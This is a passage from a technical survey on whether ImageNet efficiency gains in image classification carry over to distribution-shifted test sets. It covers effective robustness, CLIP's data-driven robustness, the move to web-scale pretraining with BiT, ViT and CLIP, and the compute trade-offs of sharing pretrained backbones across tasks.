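The line through AlexNet and PNASNet has u = 0.94 and v = −0.31. In this model, the new images are harder on average and slightly more varied in difficulty. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration. Its main assumption is that a single number, s, describes everything relevant about a network. If that holds, two networks with equal accuracy on ImageNet must also have equal accuracy on the new images, however much compute each used, so the entire efficiency gain carries over.

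Miller and colleagues used more than 3,000 trained models to test how widely such lines occur. The table gives R², the share of the variation in probit scores on the shifted images that a straight line accounts for.

| Training images | Shifted test images | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
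| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with new lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, after ImageNet pretraining | Cameras at new sites | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | Cameras at new sites | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10, even methods as old as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images, fall on the line. Partly trained networks do too (R² = 0.99). This matters for the 44-fold gain because EfficientNet-b0 was trained for only four epochs. If partly trained networks fell off the line, EfficientNet-b0 might have matched AlexNet on ImageNet but not on new photographs.

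### Where the line breaks down

The clearest exception is Camelyon17, where models decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data and uses different staining and imaging. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranges from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs does not remove this spread, and strong data augmentation only reduces it. Miller and colleagues suspect that many patches from one slide or hospital are so similar that the test set contains less independent information than its size suggests.

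Adding noise that was independent at every pixel also broke the pattern on CIFAR-10, lowering R² to 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as real CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This agrees with their theory, which predicts a line if the shift rescales the existing variation in the images without changing its structure. The problem may be smaller on ImageNet, where they found that every corruption followed the pattern more closely than on CIFAR-10.

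Wildlife photographs are an intermediate case. For networks trained from scratch, performance at familiar camera sites explains only about half of the variation in performance at new ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line relating the two, and fit it more closely. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied photographs help a network recognise animals from angles that the training cameras never covered. On satellite images, which all look straight down, pretraining raised the scores, but the networks stayed on the same line as those trained from scratch.

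### Effective robustness

Because networks with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on shifted images too, a high score on shifted images doesn't show that a method has made a network more robust. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the score that the line predicts. If acc₁ is a network's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy expected from a standard network with the same acc₁, the effective robustness is:

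ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

ResNet-152, trained from scratch on ImageNet, scores 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNetV2. The published line predicts an ImageNetV2 score of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, so ρ, the actual score minus the predicted one, is 0.3 points. This is indistinguishable from zero, because the margin of error on the ImageNetV2 score is 0.9 points.

EfficientNet-L2 with NoisyStudent training was also trained on 300 million images from Google's JFT collection. A standard network with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, but this one loses 7.5, so its ρ is 1.1 points. The expected loss comes from Taori and colleagues' baseline, which they fitted in log-odds rather than raw percentages.

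Under the simple model of downstream gains, even the second result is worth less than one doubling of compute. An advantage of 1.1 points at 80% accuracy is about 0.07 in log-odds, while each doubling adds about 0.09 on ImageNetV2 in that model.

Taori and colleagues applied this test to 204 networks in 213 settings. These included 78 standard networks, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and 86 whose developers had tried to improve robustness. The standard networks follow the line almost perfectly on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and slightly less closely on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). Neither changes in architecture nor most of the methods designed for robustness substantially improved it beyond what standard accuracy predicted.

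A network can have a positive ρ and still be less accurate on changed images than an ordinary network, as adversarial training shows. Adversarially trained networks learn from images altered slightly to fool them. On two tests in which a network must classify all of several similar video frames correctly, these networks had an average ρ of 6.7 and 4.9 points. But the ResNet-50 versions scored an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points lower on the same tests than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their ρ was positive because their standard accuracy had fallen even further. Taori and colleagues call the difference in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and consider a method useful only if both this and ρ are positive.

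Robustness to synthetic corruptions did not reliably predict robustness to new photographs. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A developer can therefore make a network much better at handling blur or noise without noticeably improving its performance on ordinary photographs.

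More varied training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, but the gains were uneven. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 of the classes in the full ImageNet collection had an effective robustness (ρ) of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT's 300 million images had −0.23. The full ImageNet collection has only about 14 million photographs, so the amount of data can't be the main factor. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, as small as 1/32 of the original, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change.

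The results were different on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions such as drawings and sculptures. Extra data raised ρ by as much as 29.1 points, and some methods that used only ImageNet also had a large effect. Combining two forms of data augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave a ρ of 11.2. A network trained with another method, AdvProp, reached 57.8%, the best score without extra data, with a ρ of 7.5. An ImageNet score can therefore leave out a large part of what a training method contributes on such images.

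### Why CLIP leaves the line

CLIP, which learns to match images with captions from the web, moved much further than earlier networks from the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on shifted images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, averages accuracy over seven natural shifts. Zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted images by up to 75%.

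Suppose a standard network scores 76% on ImageNet and 56% on shifted images. A model with the same ImageNet accuracy and a gap 75% smaller would score 71% on the shifted images. If each doubling of compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on those images by 0.1, the standard method would need between six and seven doublings, or roughly 90 times the compute, to reach 71%.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP's robustness advantage came mostly from natural shifts and that CLIP generally did not improve on the corresponding standard models in the paper's other tests. On ImageNetV2, an exception among the natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP had positive effective robustness but no advantage in relative robustness. This is unsurprising because ImageNetV2 follows ImageNet so closely that a model that is less accurate on ImageNet has little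 room to do better on ImageNetV2.

CLIP differs from a standard ImageNet network in several ways. It learns from captions rather than class labels, it is trained on a different and much larger set of images, and in zero-shot use it is not fitted to ImageNet's labels. Experiments have varied these factors one at a time.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested whether learning from language explains CLIP's robustness. It trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same images from ImageNet-Captions, a set of ImageNet photographs with accompanying text, so that only the form of supervision differed. At a given ImageNet accuracy, both groups were about equally accurate on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from captions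 is therefore not enough to produce that robustness. The paper attributes it to CLIP's training data, largely by elimination. The experiment doesn't identify which property of the web images matters, or rule out that captions help only in much larger datasets.

*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compares models with the same type of backbone before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Fine-tuning lowered the effective robustness of models pretrained on web data, but a significant part remained. CLIP models trained only on ImageNet-Captions had no effective robustness, even when used zero-shot. Avoiding ImageNet's labels therefore contributes to effective robustness but can't be its main source.

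Even if CLIP's training data is responsible for its robustness, close matches between training and test images are not a sufficient explanation. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many sketches and paintings like those in the shifted test sets, so the test images may not be new to CLIP. For *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from a web dataset until its similarity to those test sets was no greater than ImageNet's, then retrained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall.

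Removing the closest matches still leaves other drawings in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), many of the same researchers separated web images by style and trained CLIP on natural photographs alone or on renditions alone. They concluded that having seen images of the same style as the test images accounts for a significant part of CLIP's performance. The two results are compatible, because a model may not need near-copies of the test images to recognise a sketched dog but still need to have seen plenty of sketches.

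The evidence from these experiments points mainly to CLIP's training images as the source of its robustness, and none of it suggests a more efficient architecture is responsible. A measure of how efficiently models train from scratch on ImageNet holds the training images constant.

### Newer transformers and shifted images

Most of the networks behind the ImageNet lines are convolutional, but Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025) studied 3,000 vision transformers in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They used eight shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, and conclude that ImageNet accuracy is not a very good indicator of accuracy on shifted images. Among designs whose ImageNet accuracies differed by 1.39 points on average, accuracies on shifted images differed by 3.80 points on average, and by up to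 11.85 points on one of the tests.

The range of networks explains much of the apparent conflict with the straight-line results. Taori and colleagues' standard networks run from AlexNet to EfficientNet, while the 1,000 largest designs here span 0.56 points of ImageNet accuracy. At this level of accuracy, the margin of error for a single network tested on 50,000 images is about 0.3 points. Some of that error cancels when all the networks classify the same images, but the range is still too narrow for a strong correlation. A line that fits seven years of progress very well can therefore be of little use for choosing between two nearly equal designs.

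Ho and colleagues trained three large "supernets" and extracted 3,000 smaller networks that inherited their weights, rather than training each network separately. Earlier work had found that such networks perform about as well on ImageNet as separately trained ones, but they may respond differently to shifts.

In architecture search, the designs with the best ImageNet accuracy for their size generally weren't the best on shifted images. Width, the length of the list of numbers representing each image patch, was a better guide to accuracy on these images than depth. In a check with networks trained separately on 100 ImageNet classes, raising a standard transformer's width from 768 to 840 increased its ImageNet-R accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%. Increasing the number of layers instead, from 12 to 16, lowered it to 37.8%, even though that network had more weights.

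An effect this large warrants caution. A 9% increase in width raised the score by nearly seven points, yet a much larger transformer with a width of 1,024 scored only 44.3%. The paper gives one score per design and doesn't list the same networks' accuracies on ordinary photographs, so the wider network may be a better classifier in general rather than a more robust one.

### Corrupted images in detection and segmentation

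*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) extends the question to 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. It measures generalization by the worst score a model gets under any of the corruptions at medium strength. For detectors on COCO, this measure has a strong positive correlation with the score on clean images. For segmentation, the paper reports "some correlation" in the text but a strong one in its summary table. In both tasks, models with transformer backbones were generally more robust to corruption than those with convolutional ones, although one large ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers.

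The paper also shows that robustness has not improved as fast as clean scores. Efficiency gains can still hold in full on corrupted images, provided that models with equal clean scores also have equal corrupted scores. The advantage of transformers is more of a problem for the ImageNet figure, because two kinds of backbone with equal clean scores may have different corrupted scores.

The worst-case measure makes it difficult to estimate how much compute one detector's advantage is equivalent to. Nearly all the detectors failed on a few severe corruptions, such as simulated motion blur and fog that take the depth of the scene into account, so their worst scores are all very low. An average over corruptions would give a clearer estimate.

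The segmentation models were also tested on real photographs taken in adverse driving conditions. Their scores on these correlate strongly with their scores on synthetic corruptions, and the paper concludes that synthetic corruptions can stand in for real shifts. Taori and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion for classification, but they had first subtracted the part of each score that standard accuracy predicts. Two tests can rank models similarly overall but differ on which models are more robust than their standard accuracy predicts. Synthetic fog is also a more natural substitute for real fog than for a new set of Flickr photographs. The detectors were tested only on synthetically altered images, so the benchmark provides no comparable evidence for them.

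### Which shifts a from-scratch gain survives

The evidence that efficiency gains on ImageNet carry over to other images is strongest for new photographs of the same general kind. From AlexNet to PNASNet, the log-odds of accuracy rose 0.91 times as much on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so if a doubling of compute adds 0.1 on ImageNet, it adds about 0.09 on ImageNetV2. An offset from the line relating the two scores, if as large as the margin of error on ResNet-152's score, would be equivalent to less than half a doubling of compute. It would change a 44-fold efficiency gain to somewhere between 32-fold and 60-fold, and the halving time would be between 14 and 17 months. This assumes that EfficientNet-b0 lies as close to the line after four epochs as fully trained networks do.

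Individual networks can deviate more from the line on ObjectNet because the fit is looser, but newer architectures don't generally fall below it. Most of the gain should therefore hold for unusual viewpoints too. ImageNet-A can't be used to test the 44-fold figure, because networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from guessing, so AlexNet's score there is not a meaningful target. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra percentage point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, largely because ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 got wrong.

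How well an ImageNet efficiency gain carries over to renditions and synthetic corruptions depends on where the gain came from. A more efficient architecture will probably keep much of its advantage, but a change in data augmentation can add a large offset that ImageNet accuracy doesn't reveal. On ImageNet-R, AdvProp raised a network's accuracy 7.5 points above the expected 50.3%, to 57.8%, a gain of about 0.3 in log-odds. With a slope of 1, that corresponds to three doublings, which would make AdvProp about eight times more efficient on renditions than its ImageNet accuracy implies, before counting the extra compute for generating the altered training images.

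Predicting whether an ImageNet gain will hold in new places or with new instruments requires evidence from the application itself. The gain must first carry over to familiar images of the new task, and the earlier results on practical datasets make that uncertain. If it does carry over on satellite images, it should also hold in later years, because accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on later ones are closely correlated. With wildlife cameras, the gain may change considerably at new sites. On Camelyon17, two networks with equal accuracy at the familiar hospitals can differ by up to 45 points at the new one.

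## How the frontier moved to web-scale pretraining

Web images were the main source of CLIP's robustness, and they also raised ordinary accuracy. From about 2017, developers of the most accurate image models pretrained them on hundreds of millions of web images, and later billions, and used ImageNet mainly for fine-tuning and testing.

| Training set | Year | Images | Labels or text |
|---|---|---|---|
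| ImageNet | 2012 | 1.28 million | 1,000 classes, checked by people |
| JFT-300M | 2017 | 300 million | 18,291 classes, assigned by an algorithm |
| Instagram | 2018 | Up to 3.5 billion | Up to 17,000 hashtags |
| CLIP's web images | 2021 | 400 million | Captions and other accompanying text |
| JFT-3B | 2021 | Nearly 3 billion | About 30,000 classes, mostly automatic |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.85 billion | Captions and other accompanying text |

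### Noisy labels in very large numbers

Between 2012 and 2017, processors became more powerful and networks grew larger, but the usual training set stayed the same size. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of training on a much larger dataset, JFT-300M, which Google derived from the data behind its image search. An algorithm chose the labels using web signals, links between pages and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong, and the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The classes were also very uneven, with over two million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors.

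Pretraining a ResNet-101 on JFT-300M took about two months on 50 GPUs. After fine-tuning, it scored 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained from scratch. A detector built on the pretrained network scored 37.4 on COCO, compared with 34.3 for the baseline.

Measured by ImageNet accuracy alone, the extra training was inefficient. Including fine-tuning, the JFT network processed about eight times as many images as the one trained from scratch, but its accuracy was only 0.10 higher in log-odds, which is equivalent to one doubling of compute under the simple model of downstream gains. On COCO, the gain is equivalent to about 11 times the compute if the exponent of 50 from the published detection results is right. That exponent is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that ImageNet accuracy understated the benefit of the extra images.

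In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images to predict users' hashtags instead of class labels. Hashtags are free to collect but noisy. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) points out that some, such as "#repost", don't describe the picture, and that users leave most of what a picture shows untagged. Even so, the best network reached 85.4% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 79.8% for the same design trained only on ImageNet. The gain on COCO was smaller, from 43.7 to 45.2.

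The best choice of hashtags depended on the target task. With nearly a billion images, a set of 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet's classes gave the highest ImageNet accuracy. A broader set of 17,000 was better for recognising bird species, types of scene and a larger selection of 9,000 ImageNet classes. A developer who chose the pretraining data by ImageNet accuracy would therefore have picked the worse set for those three tasks.

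### Larger networks and longer training

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer et al., 2019) trained the same ResNets on three datasets: ImageNet, ImageNet-21k (the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images) and JFT-300M. The largest network had 152 layers, each four times the usual width, and 928 million weights. After fine-tuning, its accuracy on ImageNet was 81.3% with pretraining on ImageNet, 85.4% with ImageNet-21k and 87.5% with JFT-300M. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet also raised its accuracy on a flower dataset from 89.9% to 99.3%.

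These gains would not have shown up in a short training run. The usual training run on ImageNet processes about 100 million images, counting repeats. When Kolesnikov and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-21k with the same budget, it did worse on ImageNet than one trained on ImageNet itself. The larger dataset helped only when they trained for three or ten times as long. On JFT-300M, performance seemed to have stopped improving after eight GPU-weeks, but it was clearly better after eight GPU-months.

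The size of the network mattered too. A standard ResNet-50 could do worse after training on JFT-300M than after training on ImageNet-21k, so anyone who tested only that network might have concluded that more data doesn't help. The 44-fold efficiency gain comes from even smaller runs, since EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth as many operations per image as ResNet-50 and reached AlexNet's accuracy in four epochs. Experiments of that size show which methods are efficient on small budgets but give little indication of which will benefit most from large ones.

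### The Vision Transformer's reversal

The clearest example is the Vision Transformer (ViT), which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). ViT cuts an image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 image becomes 196 patches. The network converts each patch into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and processes the sequence much as a language model processes words.

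Convolutional networks have useful built-in assumptions about images. They combine neighbouring pixels first and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. In a ViT, any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer, and the network must learn most spatial relationships from its training images. This is a disadvantage when images are scarce, but may help when there are enough to learn better rules than the built-in ones.

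The table compares ImageNet accuracy for the largest BiT network and ViT-L/16, a ViT with 307 million weights. The last column shows ViT-L/16 when it is fine-tuned on larger images and its weights are averaged over training steps.

| Pretraining images | BiT (%) | ViT-L/16 (%) | ViT-L/16, improved fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.28 million | 81.3 | 76.5 | – |
| ImageNet-21k, 14 million | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
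| JFT-300M, 300 million | 87.5 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the ViT is 4.8 points behind BiT. At 0.1 in log-odds per doubling of compute, this gap equals about seven times the compute, although the BiT network is also three times as large. When the models are trained on JFT-300M, the gap disappears. The ViT's final lead of 0.2 points is weak evidence by itself because it depends on the improved fine-tuning.

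Dosovitskiy and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing networks that need similar amounts of compute. They trained a small ViT and a ResNet-50 on random subsets of JFT-300M, with the same settings for every subset, and fitted linear classifiers to the frozen features. The ViT did much worse with 9 million images but better with 90 million or more. A larger ViT and a larger ResNet showed the same pattern. All the images came from the same source, so the number of images must have caused the reversal.

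Pretraining on JFT-300M took 680 TPUv3-core-days (days of running one core of Google's third-generation AI chip) for ViT-L/16 and 9,900 for BiT. This 15-fold difference exaggerates the architecture's advantage, because BiT trained for 40 epochs and the ViT for at most 14, with a different optimizer. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network under similar conditions, ViTs needed a quarter to half as much compute to reach the same average score on five datasets. For example, a triple-width ResNet-200 reached 87.2% on ImageNet with 3,306 exaflops (billion billion operations), and ViT-L/16 reached 87.1% with 1,567.

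A from-scratch test would therefore have ranked the two architectures wrongly for frontier developers. It would also have given no efficiency figure for the ViT at BiT's accuracy of 81.3%, because no ViT trained only on ImageNet reached that accuracy. In the simple model, the ViT's offset from the convolutional networks' line changes from negative to positive as the number of pretraining images grows, so no single correction factor could turn its ImageNet result into a prediction for JFT-300M.

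Better training settings might have reduced the initial deficit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that strong regularization, which discourages a network from memorising its training images, was essential when training ViTs on ImageNet alone. Even after they tuned three regularization techniques, the large ViT did worse than the smaller ViT-B/16. Goldblum and colleagues found that plain ViTs trained only on ImageNet also trailed ResNet-101, but SwinV2-Tiny almost matched it. SwinV2's small windows build in an assumption about neighbouring pixels, which may remove most of the deficit.

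The ViT is a single case, so it doesn't show how often ImageNet results are misleading about new architectures. But it was unusually important, because later frontier models used the same design.

### Learning from captions

Class labels limit a network to a fixed list of concepts. Instead of using such labels, OpenAI trained CLIP on text that already accompanied images on the web. It searched for image–text pairs using 500,000 queries, mostly words and phrases common in Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query so that popular subjects wouldn't dominate. This produced 400 million pairs. The largest suitable public collection had contained 100 million photographs, but many of their titles were automatic file names, and only 15 million photographs had a title or description in English.

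CLIP's developers first trained a network to generate the caption for each image, but this was slow because people describe the same picture in many ways. They switched to the easier task of matching images with their captions. This objective is called contrastive because the network learns by comparing correct pairs with incorrect ones.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a list of numbers. The similarity of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between their two lists, multiplied by a learned scaling factor. Suppose a batch has three captioned photographs, of a dog, a bicycle and a barn. Three of the nine possible pairings are correct. The table gives invented similarities after scaling.

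| | "My dog on the beach" | "Bicycle for sale" | "An old red barn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Bicycle photograph | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Barn photograph | 4 | 1 | 5 |

To turn the first row into probabilities, CLIP raises e to the power of each similarity and divides by the row's total:

P(dog caption | dog photograph) = e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e⁴) = 0.87

The corresponding probabilities are 0.98 for the bicycle and 0.72 for the barn. The penalty for each photograph is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the barn, which has the lowest probability, contributes most. CLIP then does the same for each column, computing the probability that each photograph belongs to the caption. The loss is the average of the row and column penalties, which is 0.17 in this example, compared with 1.10 for random guessing. Training adjusts both encoders to reduce the loss, which increases the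 similarity of the correct pairs relative to the incorrect ones.

CLIP trained on batches of 32,768 image–text pairs, so it had to match each caption to the correct image among 32,768 candidates. It went through the whole dataset 32 times, processing 12.8 billion pairs in total. Its largest vision transformer (ViT) trained for 12 days on 256 GPUs.

Zero-shot classification uses the same comparison with class names in place of captions. To classify the dog photograph, a user could write "A photo of a dog", "A photo of a bicycle" and "A photo of a barn" and choose the text most similar to the image. For ImageNet, CLIP encodes descriptions of all 1,000 classes once and reuses the encodings for every image. The wording matters because a class name alone can be ambiguous. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Adding "A photo of a" raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and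 averaging 80 wordings added another 3.5.

The best CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. To reach that accuracy, CLIP used a larger network and processed about 110 times as many images as a standard 90-epoch ImageNet run, so it would count as a large step backwards by the measure behind the 44-fold gain.

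The extra compute gave models abilities that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe fitted to ResNet-50's features on each dataset's labelled images. CLIP did better on 16 of 27 datasets, including two for recognising actions in videos. However, it was weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes and counting objects. Learning from web captions therefore didn't remove the difficulty that ImageNet-trained networks had shown with specialised images.

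OpenAI's dataset was private. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes an open alternative with 5.85 billion image–text pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, and uses it to replicate CLIP. The pairs were selected with a CLIP model, so a full account of the compute behind a model trained on LAION-5B would include some share of the compute used to train the original CLIP.

### Larger models and saturated scores

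The supervised approach continued alongside CLIP. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) trained ViTs on up to three billion images from JFT-3B. The largest, ViT-G/14, had nearly two billion weights and reached 90.45% on ImageNet.

Small models gained nothing from a larger sample of JFT-3B, but the largest still improved when the sample grew from one billion to three billion images. Switching from JFT-300M to JFT-3B also raised ImageNet accuracy by about a point for both small and large models, with no other increase in scale. The advantage appeared before the models had gone through JFT-300M once, so avoiding repeated images can't be the only reason. The new dataset may have had better labels or more varied images.

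By then ImageNet accuracy had become a poor way to tell the best models apart. ViT-G/14 was 1.9 points ahead of the earlier ViT-H/14 on the original labels but only 0.1 ahead on the corrected labels from *Are we done with ImageNet?*. Zhai and colleagues take the corrected-label results as a sign that the task is close to saturation. With just ten labelled images per class, ViT-G/14 led by more than five points.

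Very different methods also produced nearly the same score. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reports 90.35% for a model with 14.7 billion weights that uses only some of its components for each part of an image. Training it took 16,800 TPUv3-core-days. The paper compares it with Meta Pseudo-Labelling, which trains an EfficientNet on automatically labelled JFT images and reached 90.2% after 22,500 core-days. Using a quarter less compute for almost equal accuracy is a real efficiency gain, but only organisations with access to tens of thousands of core-days could measure it.

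Newer backbones continue the approaches of the early 2020s. DINOv3 (2025) learns mainly from unlabelled web images, while SigLIP 2 (2025) learns from image–text pairs, as CLIP does. Developers also use encoders trained on image–text pairs in multimodal language models, where the encoder turns an image into features that the language model uses to answer questions about the image.

In 2026, the best model depends on the task. On Volkov and colleagues' corrected ImageNet labels, EVA-02 scored higher than a SigLIP 2 model and much higher than GPT-5.4. DINOv3 has the best detection and segmentation results of the backbones discussed here. GPT-5.4 can describe a scene or read a chart, which none of the others can do alone, so its low ImageNet score is a poor measure of its overall ability with images.

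### How much of the improvement came from algorithms

Erdil and Besiroglu used their fitted formula to divide the improvement between pairs of well-known models into shares for algorithms, compute and data. This division is difficult because each input's contribution depends on the others. For example, the medium-sized ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet scores 77.9%, and the larger ViT-L/16 trained on JFT-300M for seven epochs scores 86.3%, an improvement of 8.4 points. Enlarging the network first lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, and changing the data then raises it by 9.8. Changing the data first raises accuracy by 6.2 points, and enlarging the network then adds 2.2.

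Shapley values, a method from game theory, resolve this by averaging each change's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, the larger network gets credit for 0.4 points and the change of data, which also involved much longer training, gets 8.0. With three inputs there are six orders. The table gives some of Erdil and Besiroglu's shares. ResNeXt-101 is a convolutional network trained on ImageNet alone, BiT-L is the BiT network trained on JFT-300M, and ViT-e is a later and larger Vision Transformer.

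| Improvement | Algorithms (%) | Compute (%) | Data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9 | 35.1 | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 70.6 | 29.3 | – |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8 | 47.2 | 12.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9 | 49.8 | 25.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 | 30.1 | 45.3 | 24.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 30.3 | 41.6 | 28.1 |

Algorithms account for most of the improvement during the period when the training images stay the same. From ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, they account for only about a quarter, and extra data accounts for about another quarter. An efficiency figure for training from scratch covers only the algorithmic share, so it represents progress in the first period much better than in the second.

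The paper's figures for the improvements don't add up. It lists a gain of 24.0 points from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and 6.6 from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, but only 24.2 from AlexNet to BiT-L. The 24.0 is probably an error, since 17.6 would be consistent with the other two figures. If so, algorithms contributed about 12 points from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and 1.6 from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L.

The share falls mainly because developers increased compute and data so much. It isn't evidence that algorithms improved more slowly, because the formula assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress and so can't show a slowdown. The formula also estimates algorithmic progress from a model's publication date, not its design. It therefore gives BiT-L as much algorithmic progress as any other model published at the same time, even though BiT's developers deliberately used a standard ResNet and few new techniques.

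Separating the effects of data and compute is also difficult. BiT gained nothing from ImageNet-21k until its developers trained it for longer, so part of the gain required both the extra images and the extra compute. Shapley values are a reasonable way to divide this joint gain, but they don't predict what either input would have achieved alone.

### Sharing the cost of pretraining

The efficiency of training from scratch is easy to define because each training run serves one task. A pretrained backbone can be used for many tasks, so its efficiency depends on how many of them share the pretraining compute.

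Let S be the compute needed to train a model from scratch for one task, P the compute for pretraining a backbone, and F the compute for fine-tuning it on one task. For N tasks of similar size, training from scratch costs N × S and the pretrained route costs P + N × F. Pretraining uses less compute in total when:

P + N × F < N × S

N > P / (S − F)

If pretraining takes 1,000 times as much compute as training one model from scratch, and fine-tuning takes a tenth as much as training from scratch, then each fine-tuned task saves 0.9 of a from-scratch run. The break-even point is therefore 1,000 / 0.9, or about 1,111 tasks.

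| Tasks sharing the backbone | Compute per task, as a multiple of S |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000.1 |
| 100 | 10.1 |
| 1,111 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 |

The same backbone therefore needs ten times as much compute per task as training from scratch if 100 tasks share it, and a fifth as much if 10,000 do. Its efficiency can't be expressed as a single number without specifying N. The reduction in compute can't exceed tenfold for any N, because every task still needs fine-tuning.

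The assumed ratio of 1,000 is realistic for the Vision Transformers. A ResNet-50 would need about 2.7 exaflops to train for 90 epochs on ImageNet, based on Dosovitskiy and colleagues' compute figures. Pretraining ViT-L/16 on JFT-300M took 1,567 exaflops, nearly 600 times as much, and ViT-H/14 took 4,262, nearly 1,600 times as much.

The ratio is much lower if the alternative is to train the same large network from scratch. BiT-L processed about 12 billion images in pretraining, compared with 115 million for a 90-epoch run on ImageNet. Fine-tuning on a large dataset used 20,000 steps of 512 images, or about 10 million images. Measured in images, P is about 104S and F is about 0.09S, so the break-even point is about 114 tasks. The fine-tuning images were larger, so counting pixels instead raises the break-even point to about 176 tasks.

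Which tasks to count depends partly on who can use the model. When OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, Google had not released BiT-L, so only Google's own projects could share its cost. The version of BiT trained on ImageNet-21k was public, and anyone who downloaded it added to N. Developers rarely know how many people will use a backbone, and the number keeps growing after training ends.

The calculation also assumes that both routes reach the same score, but often they don't. With only 1,000 COCO images, for example, no detector trained from scratch matched the pretrained one, so S doesn't exist.

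The number of tasks that share a backbone also affects the value of further gains in pretraining efficiency. In the table's example, halving the pretraining compute P reduces the compute per task by almost half with 100 tasks, but by less than 5% with 100,000. For a very widely used backbone, halving the fine-tuning compute would save more per task than halving P.

### ImageNet as a testbed

Researchers still develop new methods by training on ImageNet alone, including methods for text-to-image generation in 2025. A strong reason to do so is that it takes little compute. BiT-L processed about as many images in pretraining as 100 of the usual ImageNet runs.

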